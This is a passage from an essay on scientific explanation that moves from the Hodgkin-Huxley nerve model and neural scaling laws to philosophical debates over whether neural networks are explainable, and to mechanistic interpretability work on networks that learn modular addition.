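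The listener learns from the psychologist's answer that her hearing is normal and that the loudspeaker isn't broken. The answer may therefore explain her experience to someone who suspected either problem. It cannot explain the regularity, because it is only a statement of that regularity.

### Current through a nerve membrane

Philosophers have argued most about a model that is harder to classify than Balmer's. A nerve cell sends a signal along its fibre as an action potential, a brief spike in the voltage across the cell's membrane. At rest, the inside of a typical cell is 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During the spike the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts and then falls back. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, gave equations for this process in the giant nerve fibre of the squid.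 The main equation is:

I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³h·(V − V_Na) + G_l·(V − V_l)

I is the total current through a patch of membrane, and V is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores opposite charges on its two sides. C is how much charge the membrane can store, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage changes.

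The other three terms are currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by the remaining ions (the "leakage" current). Each is a conductance multiplied by a driving force, as in Ohm's law. The driving force on potassium, V − V_K, is the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which potassium has no net flow. G_K and G_Na are the largest conductances the membrane can have for potassium and sodium. n, m and h vary between 0 and 1, and n⁴ and m³h are the fractions of G_K and G_Na, respectively, available at a given moment.

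These terms form a feedback loop. When a stimulus raises the voltage far enough, the sodium conductance increases, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. The potassium conductance increases more slowly, and as it does, potassium flows out and the voltage falls.

Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that n changes according to a simple rule:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

The rates α and β depend on the voltage. In one fibre, n was 0.315 at rest. Its fourth power is about 0.01, so the membrane had about 1% of its largest potassium conductance. After a voltage shift of 109 millivolts, n settled at 0.961. Its fourth power was then about 0.85, so the conductance rose to about 85% of its largest value.

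Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fitted their records. The potassium conductance rose slowly at first and then faster when they shifted the voltage, but it fell without delay when they restored the voltage. A quantity that grows as 1 − e^(−t) rises fastest at the start, but its fourth power starts slowly. The fourth power of e^(−t) is e^(−4t), which begins to fall immediately. The fourth power therefore reproduced both the delayed rise and the immediate fall. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the rise better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

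Hodgkin and Huxley also suggested a physical picture in which potassium can cross the membrane only where four charged particles are in the right position at once. If each particle is independently in position with probability n, the probability that all four are is n⁴. They warned that this picture was unlikely to be correct.

The records came from experiments in which a device held the voltage at chosen values. Hodgkin and Huxley then used the equations, without further adjustment, to calculate what a membrane would do when nothing held its voltage. Their calculations gave the right form, size and speed of the spike, and reproduced the period afterwards when the fibre is hard to excite again. The calculated loss of potassium was too high, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

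They wrote that the agreement with experiment was no evidence that their equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes over time, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the fibre's behaviour equally well. But in the next paragraph they wrote that fairly simple changes in permeability, driven by voltage, were "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated.

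### Sketch or abstraction

Craver emphasises the first of these statements in *Why the Hodgkin and Huxley Model Does Not Explain the Action Potential*. He calls the model "an apparent dream case of covering-law explanation", because general laws of physics and chemistry, together with facts about the fibre, entail many features of the spike. This should be enough by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, but Craver argues that neuroscientists lacked crucial parts of the explanation until they could describe the molecules that change the membrane's conductance.

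In 1952, nobody knew that those molecules were proteins that form channels through the membrane and change shape to let ions pass. Craver therefore compares n, m and h to Ptolemy's circles, and quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that lookup tables could have replaced them. He accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley knew which ions crossed the membrane and why they flowed, and he regards this background knowledge as a mechanism sketch, meaning an incomplete account of a mechanism. Many biophysicists of the time were equally cautious about claiming to know the mechanism. Bertil Hille, who helped to discover how the channels work, recalled that until 1973 prominent scientists at the Biophysical Society's meetings asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications.

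Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that Craver conflates two questions. The first is how voltage changes how easily ions pass through a tiny piece of membrane, and the second is how many such changes add up to a spike in the whole cell. Levy concedes that the model does little to answer the first question but argues that it answers the second. This requires only a few assumptions about the molecules: that the membrane contains many gates, that each is either open or closed, and that each responds to the voltage independently of the others.

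Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 gates, each with a 30% chance of being open at a given voltage. About 3,000 will be open at any moment, and the number will usually be within about 50 of that. The patch's conductance is therefore almost steady, even though each gate opens and closes at random. The conductance would be just as steady whether the gates twisted open or swung on hinges. Levy calls it abstraction when an explanation leaves out details it doesn't need, such as how the gates move. A sketch, by contrast, has gaps that the scientist would fill if she could.

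Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for gates. They found that temperature strongly affected how fast the sodium conductance rose but had relatively little effect on its maximum, as expected if warmth speeds up the gates without adding new ones. They also rejected their own earlier theory, in which a carrier molecule moved sodium across the membrane, because it implied a large outward current that they did not find. In 1980 Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings from single sodium channels. The current through each channel switched on and off in random steps, and the sum of several hundred such recordings resembled the current through a whole cell. Levy points out that these recordings confirmed the assumptions about gates without revealing the structure of any channel.

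Levy's description of the abstraction as "deliberate" is harder to defend, because Hodgkin and Huxley did not know the details they supposedly chose to leave out. Hodgkin later said they had hoped to find the molecular mechanism and had settled for less. Levy acknowledges this but thinks the finished model had a different aim. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, doubts that they gave up the original aim completely, since Huxley described the equations in his Nobel lecture as a first approximation to the mechanism on the molecular scale. But whatever Hodgkin and Huxley intended, whether their model explains the spike depends on whether the missing details would have made a difference to it, and Levy has good evidence that many of them would not.

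Pence also disputes the comparison with Ptolemy. The factor h stands for inactivation, the process that shuts off the sodium current while the voltage is still raised. Because h is a separate factor, the equations imply that an experimenter could remove inactivation and leave the rest of the sodium conductance intact. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas did this by applying enzymes to the inside of the fibre. The equations also make inactivation depend directly on voltage, which turned out to be false, and researchers treated this as a defect of the model. The equations could be wrong about this only because they make claims about the membrane's inner workings.

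Pence thinks the two sides have different phenomena in mind. The action potential in a "thin" sense is the voltage spike that physiologists had recorded since the nineteenth century, while in a "thick" sense it is the whole molecular process. Hodgkin and Huxley explained the spike but gave only a rough outline of the molecular process.

This seems right, and it means that one equation can contain both kinds of formula. The sodium and potassium terms describe separate processes that together produce the spike, and experimenters can alter one without the other. The expressions n⁴ and m³h summarise how the conductances behave, as Balmer's formula summarises the lines of hydrogen. In Cummins' terms, the way the conductances depend on voltage was an effect that still needed explaining. Hodgkin and Huxley could still use it to explain the spike, so a regularity that nobody can yet explain may help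 to explain something else.

### Laws for the size of a network

The best-known formulas in machine learning are neural scaling laws, which relate how well a network performs to how large it is and how much data its developers train it on. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this one to several hundred language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

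L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of weights and other adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A term such as A/N^α is called a power law, and doubling N always shrinks it by the same proportion, here about 21%.

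DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. For a model a quarter of that size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly the same amount of computation, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on most tasks.

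The formula can therefore be used to answer some what-if questions about size and data. It doesn't describe how either model predicts a word, and it gives the same predicted loss for any two models of the same size trained on the same amount of data, even if they work differently inside. The exponents are also known less precisely than they are reported. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data they recovered from the original paper, they got a β of about 0.37 instead of 0.28.

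Several researchers have tried to derive these exponents from more basic quantities, as Bohr did with Balmer's constant. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent for network size is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. On this account, the loss falls more slowly as networks grow when the data vary in more directions. But d is hard to measure for data such as language.

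In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In their simplified model, when this overlap is strong, the loss due to interference falls roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width for many kinds of data. They found a similar pattern in openly available language models.

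Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues, in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (2026), calculated the exponent for data from two properties of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their predictions matched the loss of language models they trained on two text collections. Their result is closer to Bohr's achievement because they measured the quantities in the formula independently of the loss. But the calculation covers only the effect of more data, and there does not yet seem to be an accepted derivation of all the exponents for the largest models.

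Even a complete derivation would explain only why the loss of networks in general falls at a certain rate as they get larger. An engineer who wanted to know how one particular network works would need a different formula.

### Whether networks are already explainable

The engineer has such a formula if she has the full set of weights and knows how the units connect, because together these specify every step of the calculation exactly. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that networks are therefore already explainable, and that people who say otherwise have confused explaining a network with understanding it.

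Erasmus and colleagues begin with a general claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, that making an explanation more complex does not stop it from being an explanation. Someone can explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by citing a nearby magnet and the law that magnets attract iron. A physicist could replace that law with several more detailed ones, and add the friction of the table and the initial distance of the magnet. This explanation would be harder to understand, but the ball's movement would still follow from laws and facts. They conclude that a network's size cannot make its outputs unexplainable.

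Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity does not destroy an explanation. This does not show that the weights were an explanation to begin with, so they also rely on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. They apply each account to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. The network agreed with expert radiologists on 77% of the test images.

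In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that their conclusion is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever causes or states produced an output, known or unknown, then every output trivially has one. If an explanation is a true description that somebody can give, he thinks people can't always give one for a deep network. He tests the second claim against each of the four accounts.

**Deduction from laws.** Hempel and Oppenheim treat an explanation as a deduction from laws. For the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight and connection, along with the numbers that encode the image, and deduce the category from them. Each row of the table for network A is a small deduction of this kind.

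Páez objects that nobody can make sense of how the weights relate to the input features, and that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would predict equally well. The first objection is about understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues accept it. The second seems mistaken, because an engineer who has the network's file can read the weights and doesn't need to infer them from data. It does apply to outsiders who can only send inputs to a company's model and see the outputs, since many settings of the weights may be consistent with those data.

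His third objection is more serious. Hempel required laws to be general and did not accept a finite list of particular facts as a law, and one network's weights seem to be such a list. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the weights belong with the particular facts, and that the general premise is the rule by which every unit computes its activation. That rule is general, though it holds only because engineers built computers to carry it out. Elsewhere in his chapter, Páez himself compares a whole model to a law of nature because the model covers infinitely many inputs.

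Even if the deduction passes Hempel's test, it may not explain much, as the example of the flagpole and its shadow shows. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge such counterexamples and mention that critics trace them to the neglect of causes in Hempel's account. Their case would be more convincing if it rested on one of the causal accounts.

**Statistical laws.** Hempel also allowed explanations in which the premises only make the outcome probable. For example, a patient's BRCA1 mutation, together with the statistical law that the mutation raises the risk of breast cancer, can explain why she has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain the network's accuracy by citing its training procedure and training images. Páez makes the stronger case, pointing out that Hempel wanted to explain individual events, not a network's accuracy, and that Erasmus and colleagues never say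 how details of training could serve as statistical laws. A law that the network is usually right would not help either, because it only repeats that the network is reliable.

Wesley Salmon held that explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. His examples of causal processes are physical, such as a moving particle or a sound wave, and two processes interact when they meet and change each other. Erasmus and colleagues treat the operations of a network's layers as causal processes and the signals between units as interactions. Páez thinks this is only an analogy, because what passes between units is a number. The hardware is physical, but a program may use different components each time it runs, and he sees no way to match events in the hardware to operations in the network.

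That is true of the network as a mathematical function, but less convincing for a network running on a computer. If an engineer sets one unit's activation to 0 while the network runs, this may cause the output to change. Woodward's account of causation counts this as a causal relation whether or not anything physical travelled between the units. Páez says that an account like Woodward's would have been a more natural choice. Erasmus and colleagues set it aside because Woodward expects explanations to be deeper or more satisfying than the older accounts require, and they don't want such expectations to determine what is explainable. They could have adopted his view of causes without that expectation.

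On the fourth, mechanistic account, an explanation identifies the parts and activities that bring about a phenomenon. Erasmus and colleagues say that the mammogram network's parts are its nodes and layers, and its activities are sending and receiving signals. An investigator could go down to the computer's circuits, but investigators in every discipline stop at some level they treat as basic, and Erasmus and colleagues think the network's architecture is the sensible place to stop. Páez replies that there is no genuine mechanism without physical causes, so this objection succeeds or fails with his objection to Salmon's account. A harder question is whether a node is the right kind of part. Erasmus and colleagues allow that there may be higher-level accounts that give particular layers or nodes more intuitive jobs, but they don't think a mechanistic explanation requires one.

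### Facts, texts and readers

Páez's dilemma depends on an older disagreement about what an explanation is. On the ontic view, explanations are facts or things in the world. A burst tyre, for example, explains an accident even if nobody finds out about it. On the epistemic view, an explanation is something people give and receive, so it has to be in a form someone can grasp.

On the ontic view, Páez is right that the conclusion is trivial. Every output of a network has causes, so every output has an explanation, and the same is true of earthquakes and stomach aches. Erasmus and colleagues see this problem too, and quote Craver's statement that explanations in this sense are neither right nor wrong but "just are." They reject this version of their thesis because people who call for explainable AI are not asking for causes to exist.

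They try to hold a position between the two views. An explanation is a text, so somebody has to be able to produce it. But it counts as an explanation because it describes the world accurately in one of the four ways, whether or not anyone understands it. Understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, someone who has explained a network's outputs with the function |x| could restrict herself to positive inputs, where the function is x.

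For a network whose weights are available, this position avoids both sides of the dilemma. A printout of the weights is a true description of the network, so people can produce one. The printout also provides more than the mere fact that causes exist, since nobody has a comparable description of what causes a patient's stomach ache. The remaining disagreement is over whether a text that no one can take in should be called an explanation.

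Páez would rather drop the word "explanation". He thinks the aim should be understanding, and he measures it by what people can do with what they know, such as correctly saying what would have happened under other conditions, or repairing and improving a system. In an example he takes from De Regt, a student correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming. She knows the cause, but she doesn't understand the warming unless she also grasps how the gas produces it.

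The choice of word has practical consequences. If a bank sent a rejected applicant a printout of its loan model, the printout would be an explanation by the standard of Erasmus and colleagues, although they would presumably agree that she needed an interpretation of it. By Páez's standard, it would give her nothing she could use. If a law gave her a right to an explanation, the bank would probably prefer the standard of Erasmus and colleagues.

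A printout of the weights also includes weights that had no effect on the output, which is a fault no matter who reads it. When network A receives the input (0, 1), its second hidden unit stays at 0. The weight of −2 on that unit is then multiplied by 0, so A would return 1 whatever the weight was, but the printout still includes the −2. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a similar problem using an old example, in which someone explains that salt dissolved because it was "hexed" and all hexed salt dissolves. They accept that irrelevant additions make an explanation worse, but see no such danger in accurate networks, because nothing in a network's complexity resembles a magic spell.

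The −2 matters a great deal when both inputs are 1, but it makes no difference to the output for (0, 1). A list that doesn't separate the weights that matter from the ones that don't leaves part of the question unanswered. Which weights matter is a fact about the network, so it should concern someone who holds the ontic view as much as anyone else. Craver says that the question asked determines which facts are relevant, but that their relevance is then objective. He also accepts that a complete description of a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". Even so, his ideal description includes only features relevant to some aspect of the phenomenon, and the full set of weights may fall short of that ideal by containing too much.

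Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording's *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) describes the position of someone who has all of a network's weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, which its owner can inspect along with the activations and the training images. Neuroscientists have no such complete data for a brain, and many would expect to understand how the brain works if they did. Yet people who have this data for an artificial network still say they don't understand how it recognises a chair.

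Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the short program that produced the network is much easier to understand than the network itself, and that the same may be true of the rules by which brains develop and learn. Such an explanation covers how the network came about, but leaves open whether the finished network also has a short description of how it works. Network A can be described briefly as counting the active inputs and correcting the count when both are on. No one can tell in advance whether a network that recognises chairs has a short description too. An engineer who proposes one will have left out most of the weights, and she will need evidence that the parts she kept are the ones that produce the network's behaviour.

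## What a mechanistic explanation requires

We make a claim about network A's mechanism when we say that it counts its active inputs and corrects the count when both are on. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, collects several definitions of "mechanism". Stuart Glennan defines it as a complex system whose parts interact to produce a behaviour. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver define it as entities and the activities they engage in. These definitions differ mainly in wording. Both define a mechanism by its parts, what each part does (its operation), and how the parts are organised.

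The phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. Sodium channels belong to the mechanism that produces the voltage spike in a nerve cell, but Craver points out that DNA in the same cell does not.

The organisation of a mechanism's parts is easy to overlook, but it affects what the mechanism does. In network A, the output gives the counting unit a weight of 1 and the correcting unit a weight of −2. If an engineer exchanged these two weights, A would return −2 for the input (0, 1), although each hidden unit would still compute the same function. The same exchange would not change network B's output, because both of its outgoing weights are 1. B's organisation lies in the connections from the inputs. If the engineer exchanged the two incoming weights of B's second unit, B would have two copies of one detector, and it would return 2 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). Craver treats this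 kind of sensitivity as a symptom of organisation, since rearranging a mechanism's parts at random disturbs the whole.

### Real parts and useful fictions

Craver gives several tests for whether a proposed part is real. It should have a stable set of properties and be relevant to the phenomenon. Researchers should also be able to detect it by independent methods, use it to change other things, and find it under the conditions in which the phenomenon normally occurs. Sodium channels gradually passed these tests as biochemists isolated and sequenced them and physiologists blocked them with drugs. The charged particles that Hodgkin and Huxley imagined in the membrane had no such support in 1952.

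Operations need a test too, because anyone can pair an input with an output. Craver's examples include a blessing as the input and a nerve impulse as the output. He requires that if one feature of a mechanism acts on another, changing the first can change the second.

A researcher also has to describe the phenomenon thoroughly, including side effects that serve no purpose. When a sodium channel opens, a very small charge moves across the membrane. This charge seems to play no part in signalling, but any explanation of how the channel senses voltage has to account for it. In the textbook account, a spiral section of the protein rotates, carrying regularly spaced positive charges with it. The charge this would move equals the charge physiologists measure. Similarly, A's output of 0 for the input (2, 0) is useless to anyone who wants exclusive or, but it is evidence that A counts to 2 and then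 subtracts 2.

### Matching a model to a mechanism

David Kaplan and Craver turned these ideas into a requirement for models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They call it the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. A model explains a phenomenon only if:

- (a) the variables in the model correspond to parts, operations, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon; and
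- (b) the dependencies among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the parts of the mechanism.

The formula relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1) meets both conditions for network B but fails condition (a) for network C, which has no unit that computes relu(x2 − x1).

A model can also include the right parts but get their relations wrong. Each hidden unit in A receives x1 and x2 directly, but the statement that A "counts and then corrects" might suggest that the correcting unit takes its input from the counting unit. The activations alone don't rule this out, because the correcting unit's activation always equals relu(count − 1) when the inputs are 0 or 1. But setting the counting unit to 0 while both inputs are on leaves the correcting unit at 1, which shows that it doesn't depend on the counting unit. A model in which one unit feeds the other would therefore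 satisfy condition (a) but fail condition (b).

Kaplan and Craver discuss a standard model of cells in the early visual system that predicts a cell's response to light by subtracting one bell-shaped curve from another. Under their requirement, the subtraction only redescribes the response unless it plausibly corresponds to something that cells or their connections do.

Craver describes two scales on which a mechanistic model can fall short. One runs from a mechanism sketch, which has gaps, to an ideally complete description. Gaps do little harm when scientists mark them with a question mark or an empty box, but more when a filler term hides them. Craver lists "encode", "process" and "represent" among these terms, and all three are common in research on neural networks. For example, a researcher who says that a layer encodes the grammar of a sentence has not yet described what the layer does.

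The other scale concerns truth. A how-possibly model describes parts and operations that could produce the phenomenon, with little evidence that they do. A how-actually model describes the parts and operations that actually produce it. How-plausibly models lie in between. Craver's example of a how-possibly model is a simulation of vision written in the programming language LISP by someone who does not believe that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations.

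A model's position on one scale is a poor guide to its position on the other. A full account of A's units and weights would have no gaps, but it would be false if offered as an account of B. The statement that something in B responds when only x2 is on would be true but would leave out most of the mechanism.

### Searching for the parts

A mechanistic explanation of a trained network requires finding its parts first. For this, Rabiza recommends two strategies that William Bechtel and other philosophers identified in the history of biology.

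The first is decomposition, which can start from the task or from the system. Functional decomposition breaks the task into simpler tasks. For example, exclusive or can be broken into counting and correcting, or into detecting two separate cases and adding the results. Structural decomposition breaks the system into components, such as layers and units. Localisation then assigns the simpler tasks to the components, and the researcher has to show that something in the system performs each one. Both decompositions of exclusive or are reasonable in theory, but only one can be localised in the hidden units of network A. A researcher may also recompose the mechanism by building a working model from the proposed parts to see whether it produces the phenomenon.

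Rabiza applies these strategies to networks that classify images. Early layers tend to respond to edges and lines, and later layers to more complex shapes, so recognising a face might break down into recognising eyes, ears and noses. Rabiza doubts that single units are usually the right components. Their arithmetic is simple, but studying one in isolation seldom shows how it contributes to the network's behaviour. Patterns of activation that represent some property are better candidates, as are groups of connections that turn some of these patterns into others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, describes a similar cycle of decomposition, description and validation in current research.

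Rabiza's account mixes the mechanism of training with that of classification when it lists backpropagation among a network's activities. Backpropagation adjusts the weights during training and plays no role when the finished network classifies an image, so an explanation of that classification should leave it out.

### Silencing and swapping

Recording a unit's activations can suggest what it does, but a unit may carry information that no later step uses. Intervening on the unit can settle whether it matters. For example, blocking a nerve cell's sodium channels with tetrodotoxin stops the cell from producing spikes. Researchers can also intervene on the whole system and observe its parts, as when they inject current into a cell and record what its channels do.

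Networks make this kind of experiment cheap. Suppose that an engineer silences the second hidden unit of A and of B by holding its activation at 0:

| Input | A, intact | A, second unit silenced | B, intact | B, second unit silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A now returns the uncorrected count of 2 when both inputs are on, and B fails to detect when x2 alone is on. Their other outputs stay the same.

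Silencing is a blunt test, because it tries only one value of the unit. It may also put a large network into a state that no input would ever produce, and the resulting fault might then reveal little about normal operation. Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts developed a more demanding test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes down a proposed algorithm, pairs each of its intermediate values with a place in the network, and then proceeds as follows:

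1. Run the network on one input and record the value at the chosen place.
2. Run the network on a different input, but replace the value at that place with the recorded one.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and counts how often the outputs agree. If they agree after every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it leaves out detail but gets the causal relations right.

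For network A, the proposed algorithm might compute a count and a flag, where the flag is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, and return the count minus twice the flag. To test this, a researcher pairs the flag with A's second unit, records that unit's activation for (1, 1), which is 1, and inserts it while A is processing (0, 1). A returns 1 − 2 = −1. The algorithm also returns −1 when its flag for (0, 1) is replaced with the flag for (1, 1), because the count is still 1 and the flag is now 1. It correctly predicts a wrong answer that A would never give on its own. A and the algorithm agree for all 16 combinations of the input pair being processed and the input pair that supplies the inserted value.

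B agrees in only 6 of the 16 cases, whichever of its two units the engineer pairs with the flag. In all 6, the swap replaces a value with an identical one, so the intervention changes nothing.

Geiger and colleagues compared networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another with an algorithm that does the same task by working through the sentences piece by piece. A network based on the language model BERT matched parts of the algorithm's causal structure, while a simpler network showed no sign of that structure.

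The test gives both conditions of 3M a precise form. The pairing matches each variable to a part of the network, and the swaps test the causal relations. But an algorithm with a perfect score may not be the only one that fits, as Méloux and colleagues found with their two candidates in a single small network. A perfect score also means less if the researcher is allowed to pair the algorithm's values with arbitrarily complicated functions of the activations, because almost any algorithm can then be made to fit.

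### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to a network that was trained rather than designed by hand. The network's task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, so the answer is 17. Hours on a clock face work the same way, with 12 in place of 113.

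The network is a transformer, like current language models, but has only one layer. An embedding step turns each number into a list of 128 values. An attention step then combines information about the two numbers, and 512 hidden units process the result. The output step scores every candidate answer from 0 to 112, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs early on but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it added the remaining pairs correctly.

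They concluded that it adds by rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the network represents a number a by two values:

cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113)

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. At k = 1, the 113 numbers are evenly spaced around the circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2 degrees. Their angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. Adding the angles therefore gives the remainder without a separate step.

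The network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it cannot add the angles directly. It can get the coordinates of the sum from two standard identities. Writing w for 2πk/113:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention step and the hidden units carry out these calculations. The output step then scores each candidate c with a third identity:

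cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights and compute the last step as a weighted sum.

The resulting score, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But with one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. For 70 + 60:

| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 10 | Sum |
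|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 1.848 |
| 51 | −0.314 | 0.998 | 0.684 |

At k = 1, the network could easily confuse 17 with its neighbour 18. At k = 10, their scores are further apart, but 51 scores almost as high as 17. Adding the scores helps because different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5, 18 would score about −1.97, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, would score about 2.59.

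### The evidence from removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these waves in the weights and activations. The embedding contained only six frequencies of notable size, and later steps made significant use of only five, so the network carried some information without relying on it. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The weights from the hidden units to the scores picked out ten patterns of activation, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. As the identities require, the activations along each pattern followed the cosine or sine of the sum, which accounted for more than 90% of their variance.

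A close fit could still be a coincidence, so they also intervened. They measured the effect of each change by the loss, for which lower is better:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of the 433 units with the formula | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten patterns | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten patterns | 5.27 |

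Guessing at random among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten patterns the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The small improvements in the table matter less than they may seem to, because the intact network was already almost perfect, but they suggest that what the algorithm leaves out is mostly noise.

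Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, have since repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. They trained networks on modular arithmetic in two invented languages that share no symbols for numbers, under five combinations of tasks, and analysed 20 networks for each. Removing the relevant waves lowered accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every one.

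This is a strong case by the 3M requirement. The algorithm's variables correspond to patterns that the researchers could find and remove, and the identities correspond to steps between those patterns. However, the parts are not single units. The cosine of the sum at frequency 14, for example, is spread over all 44 units that share that frequency.

The account is still partly a sketch. It leaves out 79 hidden units that fit the formula less well, and it barely explains how relu units, which only add up their inputs and cut off negative values, can multiply cosines. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) later addressed this gap by describing the units of a trained network as voters. Each unit's vote is biased by its own frequency and starting point, but the biases largely cancel when the network adds up enough different votes.

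### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas named this algorithm the clock and reported that other networks use a different one, which they called the pizza. A pizza network also places both numbers on a circle, but it then takes their midpoint, which requires only addition. For 70 and 60 at k = 1, the midpoint is at an angle of 207.1 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 414.2 degrees, which corresponds to 17, as before.

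If two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint falls close to the centre, where its direction is hard to determine. The clock does not have this weakness. The strength of the pizza's signal is |cos(πk(a − b)/113)|. For 70 and 14, this is only 0.014 at k = 1 but 0.990 at k = 10, so another frequency can make up for the loss. A researcher can therefore look for pizza networks by checking whether the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs.

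If Zhong and colleagues are right, networks of almost the same design can learn different mechanisms for the same task. The two types of network they compared differed mainly in the attention step. Training could adjust how much attention each number received in one type, while the other always gave both numbers the same amount.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accept that the clock and the pizza are different circuits but argue that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar but less exact way.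 For 70 + 60, k = 1 leaves 17 and 18 as strong candidates, k = 10 leaves 17 and 51, and only 17 is a strong candidate at both frequencies.

In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and denies that the two types of network differ in the way Zhong and colleagues thought. They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, and examined what the hidden units receive from the attention step. In both networks, the values formed a filled disc, as midpoints would, whereas a clock should have produced only the rim. They then trained 703 networks of each type on addition modulo 59 and recorded which inputs made each hidden unit respond most strongly. The two types gave almost the same distribution, although the small difference was statistically significant.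 They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

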